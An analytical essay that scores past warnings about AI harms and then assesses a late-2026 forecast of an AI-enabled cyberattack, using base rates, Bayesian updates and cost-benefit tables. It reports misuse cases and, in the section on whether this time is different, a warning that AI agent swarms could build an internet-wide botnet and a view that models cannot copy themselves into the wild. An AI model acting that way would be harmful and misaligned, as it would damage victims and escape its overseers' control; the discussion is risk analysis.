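To add up the record, the table below gives a verdict on each of thirteen claims made since 2018, including those whose outcome is still unclear. It also shows where each claim held or failed along the chain from capability to harm, which has six links: (1) the model can do the task, (2) someone tries, (3) they get past the safeguards, (4) they do better than they would with older tools, (5) the result reaches its target and (6) the target cannot absorb the damage. "Mass" marks claims that predict mass harm when read in their strong form.

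| Claim | Date | Kind of harm | Where the chain held or broke | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic speech | February 2018 | Diffuse | All links held | Thefts of up to $25 million | Correct |
| People will misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | February 2019 | Diffuse | Broke at 2 | No visible wave | False alarm |
| People will put language models to OpenAI's four feared uses | February 2019 | Diffuse | Held for junk news; fake posts mostly broke at 5 | All four uses by 2026 | Correct |
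| Stable Diffusion will produce sexual images of real people | September 2022 | Diffuse | All links held | Thousands of models adapted to depict individuals | Correct |
| Freely copied models will unleash political disinformation | 2022 and 2023 | Mass | Broke at 4 or 5 | No large wave found | False alarm |
| ChatGPT will give unskilled criminals malicious code | March 2023 | Diffuse | 1 to 4 held in one documented case | Ransomware on sale in 2025 | Correct |
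| LLaMA will be a tool for fraud | 2023 | Diffuse | 4 unknown | Victims can't tell which model wrote a message | Undetermined |
| AI may supply all the missing pieces for a biological weapon | July 2023, for 2025 to 2026 | Mass | Broke at 1 for typical novices in mid-2025; unclear since | No such attack known | Undetermined |
| AI fakes will disrupt elections in several countries | January 2024, for the next two years | Mass | Broke mostly at 4 and 5 | No national result shown to have changed | Did not come true; public awareness may have helped |
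| AI fakes will become routine in campaigns | January 2024, for the next two years | Diffuse | 1 to 5 held; 6 unmeasured | Routine in the United States in 2026 | Correct, but late |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | January 2024, for the period to early 2026 | Diffuse | 4 unmeasured | Losses rose; AI's share unknown | Undetermined |
| Grok will make sexual images of real people | August 2025 | Diffuse | All links held | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days | Correct, but overlooked |
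| Models like Mythos could do severe damage to economies and public safety | April 2026 | Mass | 1 held; 4 unmeasured | No mass harm by the end of November | Too early |

Six of the 13 claims were correct, two were false alarms and five have no clear verdict. The 6 in 13 should not be read as a success rate because of how the list was compiled. The claims about voice fraud and Grok are included only because somebody started with a known harm and looked back for a warning. Without them, four of eleven were correct. OpenAI's 2019 announcement and the forecasts of January 2024 are each counted twice, once in a demanding reading and once in an easier one. If the easier readings are also removed, two of nine were correct.

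### How the tally changes with the scoring rule

The claims' outcomes differ most clearly by kind of harm. Of the nine claims about diffuse harm, six were correct, one was a false alarm and two are undetermined. None of the four claims about mass harm has come true, though only one is a clear false alarm.

Scoring on dates is much harsher. Only four of the thirteen claims had a deadline, and none of those clearly came true in time. AI fakes did become routine in American campaigns, but after January 2026. The US National Weather Service would count that as a failure. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) explains that a tornado warning is a false alarm even if a tornado comes at a different time or in a different place. The other five correct claims had no deadline.

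The number of correct warnings also depends on the scale of harm required. If the threshold is harm to thousands of identifiable people, the two claims about sexual images easily meet it. The voice fraud claim probably does too, since the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in a single year, though not all of them involved voices. The evidence for the ransomware claim comes from one seller, and nobody has counted the people harmed by campaign fakes or junk news.

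Under a strict rule, a forecast that nearly came true also gets no credit. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the standard measures misstate both the number of real false alarms and forecasters' skill. Romania's annulled election might count as a close call for the forecasts of January 2024, because manipulation disrupted a national vote, though there was little sign of AI-made fakes.

Tornado forecasters raise many false alarms, even with radar and decades of practice. In 2003, 76% of American tornado warnings were not followed by a confirmed tornado, and the Weather Service aimed to lower that to 70% by 2010. A low share of correct warnings about AI would not by itself show that the people giving them were incompetent.

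### What four quiet outcomes can rule out

No mass harm has followed any of the four claims about it. To see how much that shows, suppose the four are independent and mass harm has the same chance, p, of following each. The probability that all four pass quietly is then (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest chance that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

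So four quiet outcomes cannot rule out even odds of mass harm after each warning. A longer record would rule out much more:

| Warnings, none followed by mass harm | 95% upper bound on the chance per warning | Shortcut: 3 divided by the number of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

The shortcut comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, but only when the number of operations was above 30. For four warnings, it gives a bound that is far too high. The 5% is a convention. A guide from the University of York uses 2.5%, which would raise the bound for four warnings to 60%.

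The real chance could be far below this upper bound. Estimating the chance itself requires a starting belief. Someone who initially considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely should estimate 17% after four warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. Another standard way of expressing ignorance gives 10%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such starting beliefs can lead to conflicting advice, and recommend using the available information instead. If an analyst already had evidence as strong as one disaster in 100 similar cases, four more cases without a disaster would lower her estimate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 104.

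The calculation also assumes more than the record can support. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the shortcut requires the events to be independent and the probability to stay constant. The exact bound has the same requirements.

The four claims are not independent. The warnings about freely copied models and about election deepfakes concerned many of the same elections, and in both cases it was hard to get false material in front of voters who would believe it. Counting them as one case leaves three cases and raises the bound to 63%. The people who gave the warnings also overlap. Dario Amodei helped announce GPT-2, gave the biological warning and runs the company that gave the warning about Mythos, so any habit of overstating or understating danger could affect several rows of the table.

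The claims also differ. Making a virus is much harder than making a fake video, and far fewer people want to do it. The election forecasts had two years to come true, while the Mythos warning had less than eight months. An average chance for the four would not describe any of them. Models also keep improving, so the chance may change even for one kind of harm.

Even if mass harm had followed one of the four warnings, the chance of it following any given warning would still be uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 81%.

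### Why most of these warnings cannot have a Brier score

Forecasters with longer records often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

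One warning-related forecast can be scored this way. In January 2024, Britain's NCSC called more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks "unlikely" before 2025, meaning a 25% to 35% chance. Such uses apparently did not appear, so the middle of that range gives a score of (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.81. But one score reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because events correctly given a 30% chance still happen about three times in ten.

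The same agency also gave a probability, of at least 95%, for its forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the impact of cyberattacks. This is the only one of the thirteen claims in the table with a stated probability, but it can't be scored because nobody has measured AI's share of the increase. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Amodei's forecast assumed that developers would not add appropriate safeguards, and the leading ones did, so a strict scorer would count it as neither right nor wrong.

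For rare disasters, the score is of little use even when a forecast includes everything needed to score it. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a large man-made epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. If no epidemic occurs, they score 0.000009 and 0.000225. Both scores look nearly perfect, and the difference is too small to show who understood the risk better.

### Whether past false alarms discredit the next warning

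Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the fears of 2024 closely resembled those of 2020. Simon and Altay argue more broadly in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the alarm about AI and elections is part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to one new technology after another and achieve little.

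The argument is strongest when a new warning depends on a step that has failed before. For example, anyone who predicts that a last-minute deepfake will decide the 2028 US election should explain how it will reach enough undecided voters, since that is where earlier fakes failed. It is weak when applied to a different kind of threat, because the failure of fake videos to sway voters doesn't make a virus any harder to grow.

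Lists of past panics can also mislead, because some warnings remembered as false alarms were not false. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. About a third of the risks were real, and another third were still undecided. Only four cases were clear mistakes, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the precautions caused some deaths.

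Four out of 88 understates the number of false alarms, though. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had imposed regulation and there was at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine is linked to autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it is not among the four because no regulator acted on it.

The sociologist Allan Mazur started with public controversies instead of alleged mistakes. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he reviewed 31 warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of them (58%) valid. That base rate is for controversies prominent enough for an earlier researcher to list, and it may not carry over to AI. His findings about which warnings were valid may be more useful. Reports of ordinary research from recognised scientific institutions were right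 more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. Hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest, which is a reason not to dismiss a warning merely because it brings its author publicity.

Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came alone than when the news was already full of other health threats. This somewhat supports the sceptics, since warnings about AI now rarely come alone. But the pattern is a weak guide to any one case. For example, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides shortly after the American public had heard a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

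### Whether stronger models make the record obsolete

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a record set by weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. GPT-2 described fires burning under water, whereas Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness* argues similarly that even if repairs averted trouble from the Year 2000 problem, the same approach may not work against faster risks from biology and AI.

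How far this is true depends on where the chain broke. A stronger model can repair the first link, where the biological chain appears to have broken for novices in 2025, and may also repair the fourth by making AI much better than older tools. The trials of 2025 are therefore poor evidence about the models of 2028. A stronger model has much less effect on whether people want to commit mass murder, so that part of the record should stay relevant for longer. Elections are in between, because more realistic video would not solve the problem of reaching voters, but a chatbot that half the country already consults might.

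If this argument makes the record of weak models worthless, then the correct warnings about sexual images and voice fraud are also no evidence that people who warn about AI tend to be right.

### Whether one disaster justifies many false alarms

Volcano researchers have estimated how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a rare disaster. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a forecasting model on past earthquake recordings from five volcanoes and estimated what would have happened if people had acted on its alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that each false alarm would cost $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five would cause a loss of $20 million. On those assumptions, a missed eruption costs $4 million on average, so it is worth accepting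 up to eight false alarms to avoid one.

On these assumptions, acting on the alarms at Whakaari would have cut total costs by 36%. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, it would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. But that result comes from a single eruption, and the calculations assume that an evacuation removes all risk to life. At Ruapehu, also in New Zealand, no serious eruption had occurred by late in the period, so acting on the alarms was by then costing more than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues argue that risk may be building up during such a stretch and that it should not be mistaken for safety.

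This supports the principle behind the alarmed position, but most of what made the calculation possible is missing for AI. Volcanologists had recorded eruptions on which to test the model, and closing a mountain path for a few days does little harm and reliably keeps people off it. Nobody has a record of mass deaths caused by AI from which to estimate the loss, and withholding one model may not keep criminals from using another.

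A warning also burdens some people and protects others. At Whakaari, tour operators would have borne most of the cost of false alarms, while visitors, workers and rescue services would have gained most from a correct warning. Delaying an AI model hurts the company and its customers, and the people the delay protects may never have heard of the model.

### How much false alarms cost in trust

Katja Grace's case for tolerating false alarms depends on people still responding to the next alarm, and some do not. After an evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, went off by mistake many times, one resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real.

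Studies of larger groups disagree about how common this reaction is:

| Study | People | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 Americans in counties with tornado warnings | Less protective action where more warnings had been false |
| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States | No link between a county's actual share of false alarms and protective action |
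| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | 2,000 people in Britain, in an online experiment | Slightly less spending on protection after many false alarms |

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. For every 10 percentage points higher a county's false alarm rate was, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people would act in one county, about 66% would act in a county with a rate 10 points higher. Yet when asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas had been false. This makes it hard to see how false alarms could have eroded trust, and the counties may also have differed in other ways.

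Lim and colleagues' result is not decisive either. About 30% of the people they surveyed lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, and the average false alarm rate was nearly 90%. With so few places where warnings had been accurate, a real effect would have been hard to detect. They also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, but in a flood study summarised by PreventionWeb, people who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate. In both studies, people's beliefs about false alarms were not significantly related to the actual rate.

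The most worrying finding, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, is that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, even after accounting for the tornado's strength and how much warning people had. But the study compared different places, so some other difference between them might explain the result.

An experiment can avoid that problem. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), people played ten rounds of a game and could spend up to 500 points per round on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine rounds, one group had a fairly accurate forecast, with false alarms in 13% of rounds, and another had false alarms in 48%. When a warning came in the tenth round, the first group offered an average of 330 points and the second offered 305, about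 8% less. Early false alarms reduced offers as much as recent ones did, so trust did not quickly return. People whose forecasts had often missed extreme weather offered 349 points, more than either group.

On balance, this research suggests that false alarms reduce the response to warnings, but usually only modestly. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) models how trust in flood warnings rises and falls with their recent success, yet it calls the existence of the effect "debatable". None of these studies concerned AI. Governments and companies, the main audience for AI warnings, may respond differently from householders, and they have the resources to check the evidence.

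False alarms can divert attention as well as reduce trust. Simon and Altay worry that the focus on AI distracted people from older threats to elections, such as the intimidation of election officials and rules that keep citizens from voting. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on the public's worries, though newsrooms and legislatures may differ. Warnings about fakes can also backfire by leading people to doubt real images. The Atlantic Council (2024) observed that the false claim that Kamala Harris's crowd was AI-made came after months of such warnings.

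### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether to act on a warning is a different question from whether it will come true. A precaution is worthwhile when

probability of the harm × loss if it occurs × share of that loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at hacking, and there is a 5% chance that its release would lead to an attack costing $20 billion. Delaying the release by two months so that defenders can fix their software would cost $50 million and prevent a tenth of the expected loss. A year-long ban on all such models would cost $30 billion and prevent half. The last two rows apply the same ban to a model that might help someone start an epidemic costing $2 trillion. All the figures are made up.

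| Precaution | Probability | Loss | Share prevented | Expected saving | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, against a cyberattack | 5% | $20 billion | 10% | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Ban, against a cyberattack | 5% | $20 billion | 50% | $500 million | $30 billion | No |
| Ban, against an epidemic | 1% | $2 trillion | 50% | $10 billion | $30 billion | No |
| Ban, against an epidemic | 5% | $2 trillion | 50% | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes |

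The delay is worthwhile even though the warning is probably a false alarm. The ban would do more harm than the cyberattack, so it would not be justified even if the attack were certain.

The break-even probability is often easier to work out than the actual probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about managing the risks of the most advanced models, so experts are unlikely to agree that the probability is 5%. They may still agree on whether it is above the break-even point, which is 2.5% for the delay ($50 million ÷ ($20 billion × 10%)) and 3% for the ban against an epidemic.

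The share of the loss that a delay prevents can matter as much as the probability of the loss. More than five groups had copied GPT-2 within six months, and a rival's model came close behind Mythos. If competitors were about to release an equally capable model, the two-month delay might prevent only 2% of the loss instead of 10%. It would then save $20 million, less than its $50 million cost.

The 53% from the small-numbers calculation does not belong in this formula because it is a cautious upper bound. Winkler and colleagues warn that such bounds can backfire when people use them to make decisions. With 53% as the probability, the ban against an epidemic would appear to save $530 billion. The bound is also higher when there is less evidence. After a single quiet warning it is 95%, so the case for a ban would seem stronger when less was known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been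 Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the answer more pessimistic than any of them was meant to be.

The cost of a precaution should include any loss of trust if the harm does not occur. Suppose a false alarm would make people respond 8% less to a later warning, as in the British experiment, and that responding fully to it would save $1 billion. The first alarm has a 95% chance of being false, so the expected cost of lost trust is 0.95 × 8% × $1 billion, or $76 million. Adding the $50 million cost of the delay brings the total to $126 million, more than the $100 million the delay would save. The company might reduce the loss of trust by publishing its 5% estimate with the warning. People in the British experiment gave more weight to the stated probability than to how often earlier forecasts had failed, and earlier experiments found that false alarms damaged trust less when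 the forecast had included a probability.

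## Applying the record to a warning made in late 2026

On 13 November 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates gave a probability for a danger that officials and AI companies had warned about for months. Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that the fund was managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". Unlike most earlier warnings, this one has both a probability and a deadline, so a scorer can apply every step of the procedure to it.

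The other recent warnings are vaguer. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, *'Act now'*, 2026). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In October many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, 2026). Executives thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

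VandeHei and Allen (2026) talked to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The best case they described, regular outages and small scares such as losing access to a bank for a day, would fit almost any eventful 2027.

These warnings are not independent of one another. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the August letter, their executives are among the planners Curi describes, and some of the same people may be among the 50 leaders.

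### Restating the claim

"Economically destabilizing" could cover a wide range of damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage in 2017. They were plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever, but $10 billion is only about 0.01% of the world's annual output, and NotPetya did not cause a recession.

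Both could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. GovAI thinks that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. A mild reading of Bridgewater's warning might therefore require $10 billion of damage, and a strong reading $100 billion. This is the mild one:

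| Question | Bridgewater's answer | A version that strangers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | AI in general, especially open-weight models | Any AI model that the attackers used to find a flaw, write the attack or run it |
| Who would misuse it? | "Malicious actors" | Any person, group or government |
| For what harm? | An "economically destabilizing attack" | A deliberate attack that destroys data or stops services |
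| On what scale? | A whole economy | $10 billion of damage, or 10 million people without banking, internet, electricity or water for a day |
| By what date? | "Within the next year" | 13 November 2027 |
| With what probability? | One in three | 33% |
| On what conditions? | None attached to the figure | None |

The right-hand column is a guess, and Bridgewater could replace it by publishing its own threshold.

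The first row will be the hardest to apply. By late 2027 most skilled attackers will probably use AI for something, as most programmers already do, so almost any large attack would qualify if using AI were enough. But attackers can do great damage without AI, as NotPetya's makers did when they caused $10 billion of it. An attack should therefore confirm the warning only if investigators conclude that AI let the attackers do something they could not otherwise have done, or could not have done as fast or as widely. If nobody can tell, the verdict should be "undetermined".

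It also helps to write down what will not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative did this for a question that ran for roughly the first half of 2026, about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries. It excluded attempts that defenders had blocked, data thefts that did not stop any service, and most disruptions lasting less than two hours. No attack qualified. The forecasters made their final estimate, 4%, just before the question closed, so it does not apply to the whole half-year.

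### Whether outages caused by hurried repairs count

The day before Bridgewater published its warning, Microsoft's email service went down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million people without their inboxes. The next day, a router fault at a Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had ruled out cyberattacks and blamed the outages on companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before.

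Such outages should not count as the warning coming true, because the warning is about attackers and nobody had attacked. If they did count, the warning would nearly have come true in the week it appeared. It could also become self-fulfilling, because the more people believed it, the faster they would patch their systems and the more outages they would cause. The outages still did harm, and where a hurried patch caused one, the record should include it as a harm of the precaution.

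It is not clear that patches caused these outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that most were attributed to patching, but the organisations' explanations it includes don't mention patching. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. The month was also not unusually bad, with three major outages in 30 days compared with a typical five, although Americans sent nearly six million problem reports to the website Downdetector in the week to 16 November, the most in a year.

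Attar and Habib recommend paying attention to major outages before anyone knows the cause, because investors who wait for proof will act too late. That may be good advice for investors, but someone scoring the warning loses nothing by waiting until the cause is known.

Some cases will be mixed, and the scorer should decide in advance how to treat them. If attackers exploit a flaw that a hurried patch introduced, the damage should count. The disruption should also count if defenders shut down a service to contain an attack, since they would otherwise have left it running. The European Commission took some services offline for this reason after an AI-assisted attack in November and found no evidence of a data breach, according to *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026).

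### Thirty years of forecast cyber-catastrophes

In *The Day After 2*, a reply to Curi's article, Lawson (2026) argued that American cyber policy had followed the same failed script for thirty years. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath, or fear of it, will make Washington act. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

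Lawson's best example is "The Day After...in Cyberspace II", an exercise that the research institute RAND published in 1996. In its scenario, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a Middle East crisis. In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He lists many later scenarios, including the secret government exercise Eligible Receiver and the televised exercise Cyber ShockWave. He thinks planning is important, but argues that companies also use such scenarios to tell Congress a story that suits them.

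The Iranian example is telling because the motive was there and the damage was not. The rest of the list is weaker evidence, since an exercise is not a forecast. The Pentagon rehearses many wars it doesn't expect, and OpenAI told Curi that its own scenarios are "not treated as inevitable". Some of the titles on Lawson's list are films. A count of how often large attacks have actually happened is a better guide than a count of how often people have imagined them:

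| Reference class | Cases | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that destabilised a major economy, 1996 to 2026 | 0 in 30 years | Below about 10% a year |
| Cyberattacks costing about $10 billion, 1996 to 2026 | 1 in 30 years | About 3% a year |
| The same, from 2017 | 1 in 10 years | About 10% a year |
| Warnings of mass harm from AI | 0 in 4 warnings | Below about 53% per warning |

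The second and third rows assume that NotPetya is the only attack that cost that much. The third row is biased upwards because it starts in the year of the attack. The last row has too few cases to rule out Bridgewater's figure. The second row is the best starting point for the mild reading because it uses the longest record of the right kind of event.

Bridgewater's 33% is about ten times that base rate. If the yearly chance of a destabilising attack had been one in three since 1996, the probability of thirty years without one would be about 1 in 190,000. But Bridgewater's figure is only for the coming year, so the dispute is about whether that year will be unlike the previous thirty.

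Forecasts specifically about AI are too recent to add much. Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) records that in 2023 the forecasting site's users gave a 0.5% chance that, before 2025, an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country, and that the event did not happen. According to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025), the security start-up Goldilock said in January 2025 that the world had about two years to prepare for AI-powered cyber weapons that could evade existing defences, a deadline now a month away.

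A third forecast shows how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack* (2025) asked whether generative AI would play "an important causal role" in such an attack by the end of 2025, and three forecasters put the chance at 19%. On a generous reading, the answer was yes because Chinese state-sponsored attacks used Claude that year, although they are not known to have caused damage near a billion dollars.

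### Whether this time is different

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that several security specialists think established controls can manage most of the danger. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists monitoring what AI agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin objected to an essay in which Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could, within six to 12 months, build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police, which are all steps between capability and harm.

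Much of this answers a different claim from Bridgewater's. Amodei was writing about agents that act on their own. So was Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who said that Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves into the wild because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". A criminal with an open-weight model doesn't need it to copy itself, and can rent the computers to run it. Hartman's controls would restrain a company's own agents but not the criminal's. Potential victims can still use ordinary defences, such as backups and separate networks, though many have neglected these for years.

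Attar and Habib argue that conditions changed in the summer of 2026, when developers released open-weight models that were good at hacking. By their count, attacks on flaws that had no fix yet have roughly doubled since then. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. VulnCheck's median fell much less, though it covers an earlier period. MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026) reports that the surge in Bridgewater's count coincided with the release of GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model.

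That timing doesn't show that attackers used GLM 5.3. Bridgewater built its count partly from media coverage, and journalists now look harder for AI in incidents. The fund also acknowledges that people still direct the attacks. But together with the UK AI Security Institute's tests, these figures are good evidence that attacking has become easier. Thirty years of experience with human hackers is therefore a poor guide to the first link in the chain, and perhaps to the fourth, the advantage over older tools.

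The record is still informative about the sixth link, whether the target can absorb the damage. Iran's hackers had a motive and government backing, but they lacked an attack with lasting effects. AI could also help attackers do lasting damage, but it helps defenders find flaws and restore systems as well. Theory does not settle which side gains more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier writers that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender.

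A reasonable analyst could therefore start well above 3% a year and well below 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who gave a much lower figure, a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Their figure does not contradict Bridgewater's if they had in mind something much worse than a $10 billion attack.

### How much a quiet year should change anyone's mind

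Suppose an analyst considers two views equally likely. On the alarmed view, the chance of a major attack is one in three a year, or about 3.3% a month. On the sceptical view, it is 2% a year, slightly below the thirty-year base rate. The chance of six months without a major attack is √(2/3), or about 82%, on the alarmed view and √0.98, or about 99%, on the sceptical view. If six months pass without a major attack, the probability of the alarmed view falls from 50% to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.99), or about 45%.

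| Time without a major attack | Alarmed view against sceptical view | Chance of an attack in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 to 50 | 18% |
| 6 months | 45 to 55 | 16% |
| 12 months | 40 to 60 | 15% |

If no major attack occurs by November 2027, sceptics will have reason to be only slightly more confident. It would take nearly six years without one to lower the probability that the alarmed view is right from 50% to 10%, while a single major attack would raise it from 50% to 94%.

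If Curi's insiders meant a 90% chance of a major event within a year, twelve months without one would lower the probability that they were right from 50% to about 9%.

The calculation assumes a constant monthly risk, but on the alarmed view the risk should grow as open-weight models improve. If only a quarter of the year's 33% risk fell in the first six months, a quiet half-year would move the odds only to 48 to 52.

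If a year passes without mass harm, people will again argue about whether precautions prevented it. They will credit the patching, as they did after Y2K, so anyone scoring the warning should record now who isn't patching, to allow a comparison later. Attar and Habib note that some companies lack the money or the incentive to patch, and that volunteers maintain much of the software the internet runs on. Inexpensive precautions, such as backups at a hospital, are possible before the argument is settled.

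### Earlier signs

Smaller events can move the odds faster if the two views differ on how likely they are. Suppose the chance that attackers using AI will shut down a large bank or a power company for a day within six months is 60% on the alarmed view and 10% on the sceptical view. If it happens, the probability that the alarmed view is right rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 31%, a bigger drop than a year without a major attack would produce.

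Other useful evidence for the warning would be AI agents carrying out an entire attack on many organisations without human direction, or a flaw that let one attack spread through thousands of companies before anyone could fix it. The most informative evidence against it would be losses that stayed level for a year while anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos.

The signs so far are weaker. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Victims are less likely to notice attacks that fail, so these cases don't show how often such attacks succeed. Many sceptics would also have expected a few break-ins. If the alarmed view gave such cases a 95% chance and the sceptical view 80%,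 someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the alarmed view only about 54%. The attacks would not have counted under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules, because Switzerland is not in the G20.

In December the FBI warned that hackers were using AI agents to automate attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The warning supports the claim that people are attempting such attacks, but it does not measure how much damage they have done.

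### Questions to ask about any new warning

Each of these questions made a difference in at least one earlier case.

| Question | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| Did the people who gave the warning use the words that others quote? | OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". |
| Is the claim about a model in use or a later one? | In 2023 Amodei put the main biological danger two to three years ahead. |
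| What are the deadline and the probability? | Citron's co-written claim that fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" had neither. |
| What will count, and what won't? | Microsoft's email failed in November 2026, but nobody had attacked it. |
| Which link in the chain is weakest? | Election fakes in 2024 were easy to make, but few reached voters whose minds they could change. |
| What could people do without the model? | In Active Site's trial, about as many novices finished with only the internet as with chatbots. |
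| Did AI cause the harm? | Romania annulled an election after a manipulated TikTok campaign in which no famous deepfake played a part. |
| Would anyone notice the misuse? | OpenAI could watch amateurs discuss GPT-2 on forums, but it could not watch governments. |
| Have outsiders checked the evidence? | British government tests confirmed that Mythos was good at hacking, while maintainers gave many of its findings a lower severity rating. |
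| Are several warnings really one? | Kevin Esvelt helped to conceive both of the 2023 MIT studies on chatbots and pandemics. |
| Can people get the same thing elsewhere? | DALL-E 2 blocked sexual images of real people, so those who wanted them used Stable Diffusion. |
| What happened where nobody took the precaution? | Italy seemed to have ignored Y2K, but its utilities had already made repairs. |
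| What would the precaution cost if the warning were wrong? | The American swine flu campaign of 1976 caused some deaths, and the feared epidemic never came. |
| Which harm are the prominent warnings leaving out? | In 2019 politicians worried about election deepfakes when almost all deepfake videos were pornographic. |
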